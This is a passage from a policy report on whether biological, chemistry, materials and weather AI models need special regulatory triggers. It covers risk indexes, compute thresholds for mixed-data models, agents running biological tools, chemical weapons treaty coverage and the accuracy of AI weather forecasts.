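The 13 tools of high concern got a red rating, the level at which the assessors recommend action. Another 15 got amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, just over half of the total, needed no immediate action. At least eight of the red tools, or more than 60%, were open source.

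That share is worrying, but it does not show that the most capable tools are more likely to be open. Availability is one of the criteria, so an open tool may be rated red partly because it is open. This also makes the index a poor substitute for a capability test, since a developer could raise a tool's score by publishing it, without changing what it can do. Counting availability is sensible for a regulator interested in risk, and language model tests could also take it into account, since a model's score on a set of questions is the same whether the model is open or closely guarded.

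Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose which tools need deeper assessment, for example by using them or running computational tests, so a red rating alone does not justify restricting a tool. The assessors had to infer much of what a tool could do from published descriptions, whose authors have reason to emphasise success and may not mention misuse. The published index does not name the 57 tools, which avoids giving anyone a list of the most worrying ones but also prevents outside scientists from checking the ratings.

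An assessment done on paper also goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is now developing the Risk Index Observatory to update the ratings continuously. RAND plans to find new tools with automated searches, then use a specialised language model to select the ones experts should review, based on their technical descriptions. It would make summaries public and share the details with trusted governments.

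The Observatory will also include a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and release plans, and receive a risk estimate with suggested safeguards. RAND does not intend the estimate to certify that a model is safe. Developers could use the calculator before release, which is earlier than most outside assessments can take place. But using it is voluntary, and the estimate would be only as reliable as the information they entered.

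RAND has also published a risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design. According to Think Tank Weekly, it scores the severity of a possible outcome and the capability an actor would need to cause it. Separate scores are helpful because they correspond roughly to Sandbrink's distinction between raising the ceiling of harm and widening access, which a composite score could hide.

Benchmarks such as ProteinGym are cheaper and easier to repeat than expert ratings, but they do not measure danger.

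### Whether a common scale is possible

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that companies' biological evaluations of language models are already hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies are also less consistent in addressing special arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users fuller access. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and wants companies to state in advance how they will respond when a model reaches each capability threshold.

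Adding biological models makes the differences wider, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What it measures | Comparison | What a worrying result can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Share of questions answered correctly | Experts' average score | Tests with people, precautionary safeguards |
| Novice trial on a computer | Accuracy | Novices with only the internet | Stronger safeguards, a laboratory trial |
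| Novice trial in a laboratory | Share of people who complete the tasks | Novices with only the internet | Strict controls on access |
| Anthropic's expert ratings | Quality of help, from 0 to 4 | Human advisers of increasing skill | A decision on the upper threshold |
| SecureBio's refusal test | Share of high-risk prompts refused | Other language models | Better filters before release |
| Global Risk Index | Capability, maturity and availability combined | The index's own criteria | Closer examination of the tool |

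Even a standard format would require choices about how to calculate a model's effect. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4%, the chance quadruples but rises by only three percentage points. If another model raises an expert's chance from 40% to 55%, the chance rises by 15 points but less than 1.4-fold. Which model looks worse depends on the measure, so a standard would have to require both the ratio and the percentage-point change, along with the starting rate and a description of the users.

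Language models and biological models can already be compared on the same scale in narrow tasks. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to predict, using its own reasoning, which of 1,000 unpublished protein variants would work, and it outperformed a standard protein language model on the same measure. A regulator could use tests like this to stop developers from avoiding a rule by choosing a different type of model. But the test covers only one kind of prediction, and Anthropic treats the result as an early indicator that is not sufficient by itself.

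A common scale of danger is much further off. A more achievable goal would be for regulators to ask of every model how much it reduces the skill, time or laboratory work that a particular kind of user needs to cause a defined level of harm. Language model developers could answer with trials, and biological model developers with expert assessments and harmless design problems. Experts would still have to compare the answers, so it would help if regulators had some of the same experts judge both kinds of model and published how much those experts disagreed.

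Governments have started with language models. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations for the AI Act, after an earlier contract from CAISI in the United States. Having one organisation write tests for both governments should make their results easier to compare. But SecureBio says the European project will monitor how AI expands access to dangerous weapons, so it is unclear who will develop tests for specialised models that mainly help people who already have the expertise.

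## Models that mix data types and language models that run scientific tools

A lower threshold for biology or an exemption for specialised models works only if regulators can sort models by data type. Sorting is easy when a developer trains a model only on proteins or only on text. It is harder when the training data contain both, and harder still when a language model with little training on proteins can operate a protein model for its user.

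### The gap in "primarily biological"

The 2023 US order's lower threshold covered only models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI pointed out that a general model could learn from every known protein sequence without meeting that condition. Its estimate assumes about 7 billion known sequences with an average length of 200 amino acids, and one token per amino acid:

7 × 10^9 × 200 = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens

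A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens, so even if it trained on every known protein, they would make up only about 14% of its data. Its developer would not have had to report it, because its data would not be primarily biological and its compute would be a tenth of the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Yet about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of that training would be on protein data. This is 14 times the biological threshold and more than twice the total for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which the order did cover. Epoch AI thought such a model might match or outperform smaller models trained only on biology.

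Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model from 2022, is a real example of the gap. Its developers trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included large protein and genetic databases. But most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably would not apply to the model. A model trained with the same compute on biological sequences alone would have been reportable.

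The order also left open whether to count all of a model's training or only the training done by its latest developer. If a laboratory takes an existing language model and trains it further only on protein sequences, biological sequences make up all of the laboratory's own training data but perhaps 1% of all the data the model has been trained on.

### Current mixed models

Several groups now deliberately mix data types. *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOGOS, which researchers at Alibaba and Renmin University of China built by further training a general language model on 44.87 billion tokens. The training data covers proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials, all written in one shared vocabulary. The researchers suggest that AI for science may not need technical methods separate from those of language models. If they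 are right, mixed models will become more common.

LOGOS would have fallen outside the order's biological threshold whether or not a regulator counted the compute used to train the original language model. By the usual formula, the further training of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, took about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2% of the 10^23 threshold. Including the original model's training might push the total above the threshold, but biological sequences would then be a small minority of the training data.

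Some of LOGOS's training examples also mix biological and chemical notation. In these, Li and colleagues replaced certain amino acids in a protein with their chemical notation, so that one letter became a string of 16 characters. The order did not specify whether a protein written this way counts as biological sequence data.

*BioMatrix* (2026) describes a model with an even more balanced mix. Its developers trained it on about 304 billion tokens. Text and protein data made up the largest shares, followed by molecules and by data linking different kinds of biomolecule. Some of the linking data places proteins or molecules inside scientific prose. Whether the dataset is primarily biological could depend on how a regulator counts a paragraph that contains a protein sequence. This would matter only for a fairly large model, since training on that many tokens reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 55 billion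 parameters.

These gaps matter because mixed models can be good at biology. The best evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents a model with a trillion parameters, about 22 billion of them active on each token. The laboratory trained it further on 6 trillion tokens of text and images, and that stage alone took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers compared it with a smaller specialised model trained on the same biological dataset. The general model did better on 17 of 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, with an average score of 52.5 against 39.2.

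The developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language for their own model, which may explain part of the gain. The comparison also did not include a dedicated model such as Evo 2 or ESM3. Teran reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks, so general models have not replaced specialised ones. But other general models of the time, without this specialised training, scored 12 or less on the same benchmark, so the biological data clearly made a large difference, even in a model that is not primarily biological.

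The laboratory's next model makes it unclear what counts as one model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a general science model with 397 billion parameters and a separate biology module with 4 billion. The developers trained the module without changing the main model. When a user asks a question, both parts estimate how likely each possible next token is, and a small router decides how much weight to give the module:

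final probability = (1 − λ) × main model's probability + λ × module's probability

If λ is 0.4, and the main model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the module gives it 0.7, the combined probability is 0.4. Adding the module raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.9 to 60.3.

A module this small would almost never reach a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. With 4 billion parameters, it would have to train on about 4.2 trillion tokens, three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of tokens in all known proteins. Attaching a biology module would not change the main model, so a rule would need to say whether the combination is a new model and, if so, who its developer is.

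Other groups can also build on these models. *MatVerse* (2026) trained a smaller, 35-billion-parameter version of Intern-S2-Preview on about 150,000 examples from materials science. Based on that training alone, the result would count as a materials model, but the underlying model had also learned from life sciences documents.

The table treats the order's biological threshold as if it were still in force and compares it with the European Commission's two-part indicator of a general-purpose model, which is based on compute and type of output.

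| Model | Training data | 2023 order's biological threshold | EU indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Mostly text, with some biological databases | Outside, because sequences are a minority | Probably general-purpose |
| LOGOS | A general language model's data, then scientific sequences | Outside, on compute or on share | Depends on total compute and whether it still generates ordinary language |
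| BioMatrix | Text and proteins in the largest shares | Unclear | Probably general-purpose if total compute is high enough |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Text and images, including specialised scientific data | Outside, because sequences are a minority | Probably general-purpose |
| Intern-S2-Preview with biology module | General scientific data, plus biological data for the module | Outside, unless the module counts separately and is much larger | Main model probably general-purpose, module unclear |

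The two tests give developers opposite incentives. Adding a lot of text to a protein model's training data could exempt it from the US order's lower threshold, but could also bring it under the EU's rules if it learned to write.

Models trained on different types of data may also be more alike internally than their training data suggest. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models with different kinds of input, including molecules, protein sequences, three-dimensional structures and natural language, and found that their internal representations of matter were significantly aligned. This is a reason to doubt that data types mark natural boundaries between models, though it does not mean that the models have the same abilities or that a chemistry model poses the same danger as a protein model.

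### Whether agents can use biological tools

A language model does not need to be trained on biological sequences if it can run software that was trained on them. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web and running code. In June 2026, RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which assessed how well agents handle specialised biological software. It tested seven leading language models, four closed and three with open weights.

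The first part tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. In 32 of its 61 questions, agents only had to identify the tool that performs a given function. The other 29 described a biological project that carried some risk. Agents could search the web, and they answered each question both in their own words and by choosing from a list of 53 tools. If only one tool was right, a random guess from the list would be correct about 2% of the time.

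Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the multiple-choice questions about function, but many scores on the project questions were between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, since the closed models often refused to answer or a filter blocked their answers. But models that answered nearly everything also scored lower on the project questions. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the project questions may have been harder.

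In the second part, agents had to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked for immediate attention. Each agent received a tool's installed code and had up to four hours to complete a simple task. Lee and colleagues scored whether the agent ran the tool correctly and met some basic specifications, not whether its results would work in a laboratory.

Most agents could not complete the tasks every time. They usually took a sensible approach, but a single mistake in handling data often spoiled the result. Lee and colleagues think even minor corrections from a user could make agents much more reliable. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, and on one task it seemed to make performance worse. Even an expert might therefore struggle to guess which information an agent needs.

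These results are still a clear advance on earlier ones. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which the best model managed to use one biological tool only 10% of the time, and the others never did. The tasks differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The assessment probably underestimates what a person and an agent could do together, because each agent got one prompt and no further help. It also did not include people working without an agent, so it cannot show uplift. Real projects use several tools in sequence, which could multiply the errors or give the agent more chances to catch them. In their summary, Lee and colleagues accordingly conclude only that agents can manage the first steps, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend that researchers now test the agents' design abilities directly.

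### Risk from the combination

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that an agent and a biological tool may together create risks that neither shows when tested alone. Many advanced tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret output that is not in ordinary language. An agent may remove much of that difficulty without any new biological ability of its own, because the tool supplies it.

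Suppose a novice must choose a scientific tool, run it and interpret the result, with a 10% chance of getting each step right. The novice would succeed about 0.1% of the time. If a language model agent raised each chance to 80%, the success rate would be about 51%. Testing the tool would measure what it can do for experts, and a question set would measure the language model's knowledge, but neither would measure this increase.

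Connecting a chatbot to a protein model challenges Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling. Novices who can't run the protein model themselves could use it through the chatbot, and a chatbot that can't design proteins well could raise the ceiling by using the protein model. Judging either model's risk in isolation could therefore give the wrong answer. The Forum also thinks agents could help skilled groups by coordinating several tools, which may raise the ceiling further.

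The brief draws mainly on conversations with experts and describes its concerns as preliminary. RAND's results support the first part of its argument, that agents can choose tools and start to operate them. There is much less evidence that agents can combine many tools into a successful project.

Companies are already building such combinations. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery, to approved users only. Teran reports that it comes with a plugin connecting OpenAI's coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Because the main product is a language model, a threshold for models trained on biological sequences would probably not cover it, despite its biological purpose.

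### Counting biological data by amount

The simplest repair for mixed training is to replace "primarily" with an absolute amount. Epoch AI called for rules that take account of mixed training but did not propose a formula. One option would be to count only the compute spent on biological sequences:

biological training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × biological tokens

For a specialised model, this equals total training compute. For Epoch AI's hypothetical general model, it is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover both. A developer could no longer avoid the rule by adding text to the training data.

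The threshold would also cover some ordinary chatbots. A chatbot trained with 10^25 FLOP would cross it if 1% of its tokens were biological sequences. Covering them seems acceptable for a reporting requirement but harder to justify for a rule that restricts release.

Regulators would also need to define a biological token. *Intern-S1* (2025), on an earlier model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, mentions more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, well above Epoch AI's estimate for all known proteins. But scientific data can include papers and textbooks, so the figure alone does not show how many sequences the model learned from. Token counts also depend on notation, as LOGOS's 16-character amino acid shows. Regulators could avoid the notation problem by counting amino acids and DNA letters in the source data instead of tokens. They could also add up the amounts from every stage of training,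 including stages run by earlier developers.

A trigger based on the absolute amount of sequence data would still treat harmless and hazardous sequences alike. A trigger based on the use of restricted datasets works better for mixed training, because a developer who added such a dataset to a chatbot's training would have the same duty as one who added it to a protein model. However, neither trigger would cover an agent that was trained on no biological sequences and only runs a tool.

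### Testing the whole system

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations to cover agents and tools in combination. The combined system includes the language model, the tools it can use, the software connecting them and the conditions of access. Testing the whole system would measure what a user can do with it. The type of training data would also matter less, because a regulator would no longer have to decide whether a product is mainly a language model or a biological one.

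Testing every combination of language model and tool is difficult because there are so many. Ten language models and the 57 tools that the Global Risk Index examined closely make 570 pairs. If each language model could use any two of the tools together, there would be almost 16,000 combinations. New versions would soon make many of the results outdated.

It would take less work to test each new language model with a small fixed set of tools, and each new tool with one standard agent. With ten language models and 57 tools, this would take 67 rounds of testing instead of the 570 needed to test every pair. It would miss some unusual combinations, and regulators would have to update the standard agent regularly, but it would show whether a new model makes existing tools much easier to use.

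Someone also has to be responsible for the system. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI provides both the language model and the connections to the tools, so it can test them together. But when a user downloads a tool and connects it to an agent, the tool's developer may not know the system exists.

### Placing the duty on the general model

Regulators could instead make the developer of the general model responsible for what the model does with tools. There are far fewer such developers than university groups making biological software, and the developers have more money. They can also see the requests if the model runs on their servers. The Forum recommends watching for warning signs across tool use, code and data access, because a single exchange with an agent may look harmless on its own. For risky work, it suggests extra authorisation, records and human review.

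The EU's rules may provide a legal basis, since the criteria for systemic risk already include the tools a model can use. Placing the duty on language model developers would also spare the makers of specialised tools. But some of the burden would fall on legitimate users. Teran's interviews suggest that language models' safeguards already often hinder beneficial biological work.

The main objection is that this duty cannot affect a user who runs an openly available tool with an open language model. That user may not need a company's server, so nobody can monitor the work or refuse a request. This gap is more than theoretical, because RAND found that the open models performed about as well as the closed ones on one harmless design task and refused far fewer requests across the assessment. Lee and colleagues caution that the task was too basic to reveal a difference in more advanced design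 ability, but novices most need help with basic operation.

A law could require developers to test an open language model with biological tools before publishing its weights. This would help with future releases, but not with models people have already downloaded. It might not reach foreign developers either, and Chinese companies made all three open models in RAND's assessment.

The Forum accepts that no single organisation can manage these risks, and that language model developers cannot monitor every biological tool. If open agents continue to improve, developers of the most hazardous tools would therefore still need to have some duty before release, even if the tools are too hard for novices to use without help. A regulator would have to assess who could use such a tool with the best open agent available, and reassess this as the agents improve.

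## Chemistry, materials and weather models

The reasons for singling out biology are that a specialised biological model might contribute to very large harm after relatively little training, and that the controls that come after it have gaps. Chemistry, materials or weather models might have the same features, and if they did, a lower threshold for biological sequences alone would be hard to defend. Chemistry models come closest to having them. Weather models raise a different worry, that people will rely on a wrong forecast.

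### Chemistry after the 2022 commentary

In March 2022, a commentary by Urbina and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reported that someone could use a drug-discovery model to design toxic compounds. The work was purely computational, and nobody made the compounds. The commentary gave officials a vivid example of potential misuse, but its effect on policy is hard to isolate because chemical weapons experts were already following AI.

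The clearest record of this comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty that bans these weapons. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisory board, traces the board's monitoring of AI back to a 2012 report that noted the growth of chemical databases. In 2018, the board recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI. It held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the commentary, though the purpose was to carry out the 2018 recommendation. Attention to AI then grew. In February 2023, the board urged the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely, and in October 2024 a conference in Morocco on AI and the treaty drew 190 participants. The conference covered benefits as well as risks, including how to make the benefits available in every region, according to OPCW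 (2025).

US officials have usually grouped chemical and biological risks together. In November 2023, a State Department advisory board warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", quoted in Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). The previous month's executive order also covered both kinds of weapon, but its lower compute threshold applied only to biological sequence data. Developers would have had to report a chemistry model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as for a chatbot.

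In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked the public for advice on "chem-bio" models. NIST's notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), defined these as models that can help to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. That definition covers almost any chemistry model, whether or not it is dangerous. FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reports that the institute particularly wanted advice on benchmarks and evaluation tools.

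The definition treated chemistry and biology equally, but the notice described the replies as possible input for "biosecurity evaluations and mitigations". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security likewise proposed a compute threshold for biological models in its reply. Comments closed on December 3, 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), and President Trump revoked the executive order seven weeks later. None of the main US laws and bills since then sets a separate trigger for chemistry models.

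### What the Chemical Weapons Convention covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and defines them mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers a new toxic compound generated by an AI model if someone makes it to cause harm, even if the compound isn't on the convention's lists of chemicals.

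Routine monitoring is less flexible because the treaty's schedules name particular chemicals and families of chemicals that governments must declare, and a new compound may not be among them. The OPCW working group thinks AI could help the organisation anticipate such compounds.

Member states must also make the banned conduct a crime under their own law. The treaty does not regulate AI models, so a developer who publishes one for drug discovery does not violate it. However, anyone who used the model to make a weapon would already be committing a crime in most countries. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose, but it has no inspection body like the OPCW, so existing controls are stronger for chemistry than for biology.

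The working group had 15 members and a one-year mandate. It accepted that tools that speed up legitimate research could also help someone design harmful chemicals faster or with less expertise, but it did not recommend a risk trigger for AI models. Half of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own work, such as using AI to process governments' declarations and train inspectors.

The recommendations that do address misuse rely on monitoring and persuasion. The working group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, paying special attention to services that anyone can use without verification. Staff would try to make those companies aware of the risks and encourage them to manage access. The OPCW would also develop a list of signs to help national authorities recognise misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. The OPCW could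 not impose a trigger on developers itself, because the treaty binds states, which would have to pass their own laws.

### Why contagion makes a difference

A contagious disease multiplies without further effort from whoever released it. Suppose each infected person infects R others. After n rounds of infection, a single case has led to

total cases = 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

If each infected person infects two others, ten rounds of transmission turn one case into 2,047. A toxic chemical does not spread this way. Its harm is roughly limited by how much of it someone makes and releases, and people who were not exposed are mostly safe.

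Making a large quantity of a chemical takes materials, equipment and space, which inspectors and export officials can notice. Limits on quantity protect much less against an agent that spreads, so stopping a dangerous project early matters more, and a trigger on models is one of the earliest barriers available.

Chemical weapons can still kill thousands of people, as they did when Iraqi forces used them at Halabja in 1988. But that attack required a state production programme, which is the kind of activity that declarations, inspections and controls on precursor chemicals are designed to find.

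Contagion also does not separate biology neatly from chemistry. Toxins come from living things but do not spread from person to person, and both treaties cover them. Contagion therefore supports special treatment for a narrow part of biology, and gives little reason to count crop genomes or ordinary enzymes toward a lower threshold.

### How testers evaluate chemistry models

Developers mostly test how accurately chemistry models predict measured properties and reaction outcomes. As with protein models, these scores measure usefulness to scientists, not danger. Many relevant abilities are also routine. For example, drug companies predict toxicity to drop unsafe candidates early, so a capability threshold set at accurate toxicity prediction would cover much of ordinary drug development.

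Tests for chemical danger do exist for language models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab questioned 18 models about chemical hazards and checked whether they refused improper requests. The lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the 18 belonged in the yellow zone, and it said any firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling.

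That is weak evidence of danger and even weaker evidence of safety, because the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. It also does not measure what a specialised chemistry model might add. The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed sharply, so expert panels have not settled the question either. The Global Risk Index covers only biological tools.

A compute threshold would do little in this field. Consider a hypothetical chemistry model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion molecules that each take about 50 tokens to write down:

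6 × 5 × 10^7 × 5 × 10^10 = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

This is less than 1/6,000 of the old US threshold for biological models. A rule that covered it would also cover many student projects.

A data-based trigger would conflict with a long-standing practice in chemical safety. Companies and regulators publish toxicity data so that workers, doctors and firefighters know how dangerous a chemical is. A restricted tier, like the upper Biosecurity Data Levels, might be possible for some unpublished research, but much of the relevant information is public because people need it to stay safe and treat injuries.

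Large AI companies already have a capability threshold that includes chemical weapons, so language models are partly covered. For specialised chemistry models, an extra control would probably work better later, when a customer asks a commercial service to plan or carry out a synthesis. This would resemble the screening of DNA orders. The OPCW working group found that automated laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings but are becoming more modular, more commercially available and easier to run remotely. If they start to need much less human expertise, the case for checking their customers will be stronger, whichever model supplied the design.

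### What materials models predict

GNoME, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, searches for crystals that should be stable. The developers generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated the energy of each one. The developers checked the most promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and added the results to the training data to make the next round of estimates more accurate. This loop produced 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known crystals. About 380,000 remained stable when the developers compared the new structures with one another as well. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures.

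In this field, stability has an exact meaning. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not release energy by rearranging themselves into some mixture of other crystals. Researchers measure the difference per atom:

energy above hull = energy of the candidate − energy of the most stable competing mixture

If a candidate has an energy of −3.50 electronvolts per atom and the best competing mixture has −3.52, the candidate is 0.02 above the hull and will tend to break down. A candidate on or below the hull should last.

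Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals designed to have a property the user wants, such as a certain stiffness or magnetic behaviour. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step. Its developers reported that its structures were more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those from earlier generators. They also worked with a laboratory to make one of the proposed materials, and its stiffness was within 20% of the target.

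The public benchmark Matbench Discovery ranks models by how well they pick out stable crystals. Its developers warn that a model with a small average error can still misclassify many unstable crystals as stable, because so many candidates lie close to the line between the two. In the example above, an error of 0.03 electronvolts in the wrong direction would make the unstable crystal look stable.

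These scores do not show whether a material would be useful in a weapon, or even whether a factory could produce it. In 2024, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri reviewed GNoME's results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their criticism was about scientific value, but it also matters for security because a state cannot build anything from a crystal that exists only in a database.

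### Materials and export controls

The most plausible misuse is a state finding a better material for missiles, military aircraft or nuclear equipment. Governments already control exports of such materials. They agree lists of sensitive goods and related know-how in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then enforce them through national export licences. Some entries are defined by performance and can cover a material discovered after officials wrote the list, but entries that name a composition may miss it. The controls generally exclude published research, so they would probably not stop a developer from posting a materials model online.

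The 2023 order, the EU AI Act and the state laws in California and New York contain no separate trigger for materials models, and the frameworks from RAND and the National Academies concern biology. A scholar may have argued for such a trigger elsewhere, but the argument has not shaped any of the main rules. A convincing case would have to identify a dangerous programme whose obstacle is discovering a material rather than manufacturing it. Manufacturing is usually slow and expensive, and export controls already apply at that stage.

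Counting compute would also be awkward. Much of the computing behind a materials model can go into the quantum-mechanical calculations that supply its training data. When the European Commission assesses whether a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk, it counts compute used to generate private synthetic data but not public synthetic data. If a regulator treated data from quantum-mechanical calculations the same way, two identical materials models could have very different totals, depending only on whether their data were public.

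### Weather models and their training compute

Google DeepMind developed both GraphCast and GenCast. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, reports that both models were trained on data for 1979 to 2018 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and that both divide the globe into quarter-degree cells. GraphCast produces one forecast in six-hour steps, while GenCast produces many forecasts in 12-hour steps to show the range of possible outcomes. GenCast generates each step by refining random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere.

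Microsoft's Aurora is a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024) trained it on more than a million hours of data from forecasts, observations and climate simulations. They then adapted it to several tasks, including forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones, using far less computing than the original training. According to *Xaurora* (2026), there is a newer version, Aurora 1.5.

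The developers of these models report training time and hardware, not FLOP. The table converts their figures to FLOP with the European Commission's hardware formula, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed. The hardware figures for Aurora come from Bodnar and colleagues, those for GraphCast from *GraphCast* (2022), and those for the other three models from Cheon's *Sonny-ENS* (2026). AIFS-CRPS is a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Sonny-ENS is Cheon's own.

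| Model | Reported training | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | 896 days on one H100 chip, or the equivalent | 3.8 × 10^22 | 38% |
| GraphCast | About four weeks on 32 TPU chips | 1.1 × 10^22 | 11% |
| Aurora, before adaptation | About two and a half weeks on 32 A100 chips | 7.3 × 10^21 | 7% |
| GenCast | 160 days on one TPUv5 chip, or the equivalent | 1–3 × 10^21, depending on the version of the chip | 1–3% |
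| Sonny-ENS | The equivalent of 1.4 days on one A100 chip | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.02% |

All five models fall below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's example of an exempt weather model, at 10^24 FLOP, would have used about 26 times as much compute as the largest of the five. Aurora can do several quite different jobs, which might have raised a question about its generality, but it falls below the compute threshold in the Commission's indicator and does not generate language.

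Compute is also a poor guide to how good a weather model is. Cheon compared Sonny-ENS with a version of GenCast that had used more than 100 times as much training compute. On the main accuracy score for 2020, GenCast was only 2.8% better. Bodnar and colleagues found that Aurora's performance improved by about 6% with each tenfold increase in model size.

### How AI forecasts compare with physical ones

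Researchers can soon check an AI weather model's forecasts against the real weather, an advantage that biological models lack. AI weather models also face strong competition from physical models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. The European centre's physical models are widely considered the best. The centre runs an ensemble of 50 slightly different copies of its model to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

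A common score for such ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

score = average distance between the forecasts and the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

Suppose an ensemble of two forecasts gives 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21. The forecasts miss by 3 and 1, an average of 2. Two forecasts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, differ by 2 on average, and half of that is 1. The score is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. A single forecast of 18 would have scored 3. The second term rewards an ensemble whose forecasts vary to reflect uncertainty, but spreading them too widely raises the first term.

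By this score, GenCast beat the European centre's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, as Cheon recounts. Its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. On the four variables that *Xaurora* lists, GenCast was 5.1% to 18.6% better than the ensemble at three days but only 2.6% to 4.1% better at ten.

Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora matched or beat a leading physical system on 74% of air-pollution targets and 86% of ocean-wave targets. Its cyclone tracks were more accurate than those of seven forecasting centres. It produced air-pollution forecasts roughly 50,000 times faster than the physical system.

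Forecasters have started to rely on such models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by early September, DeepMind's hurricane model had the most accurate track forecasts of 2026, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) also reports that hurricane forecasters increasingly use AI.

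### Records and other rare extremes

A weather model can be accurate on average and still fail on the days that matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record in the AI models' training data. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A heatwave that covers many grid cells counts many times, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

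Across all days, GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the European centre's high-resolution physical model. On record-breaking events, the physical model won at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Their predictions behaved as though capped near the highest value in the training data. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so forecasters could not rely on one to check another. Zhang and colleagues did not test GenCast or Aurora.

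Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a more favourable result for the same three AI models. They object to tests that include only cases where an extreme occurred, because a model that always predicts extremes would do well on them. Their method also counts false alarms. It turns each single forecast into a probability distribution, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts, and scores the part of the distribution that covers extremes. On this measure, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for record-breaking thresholds.

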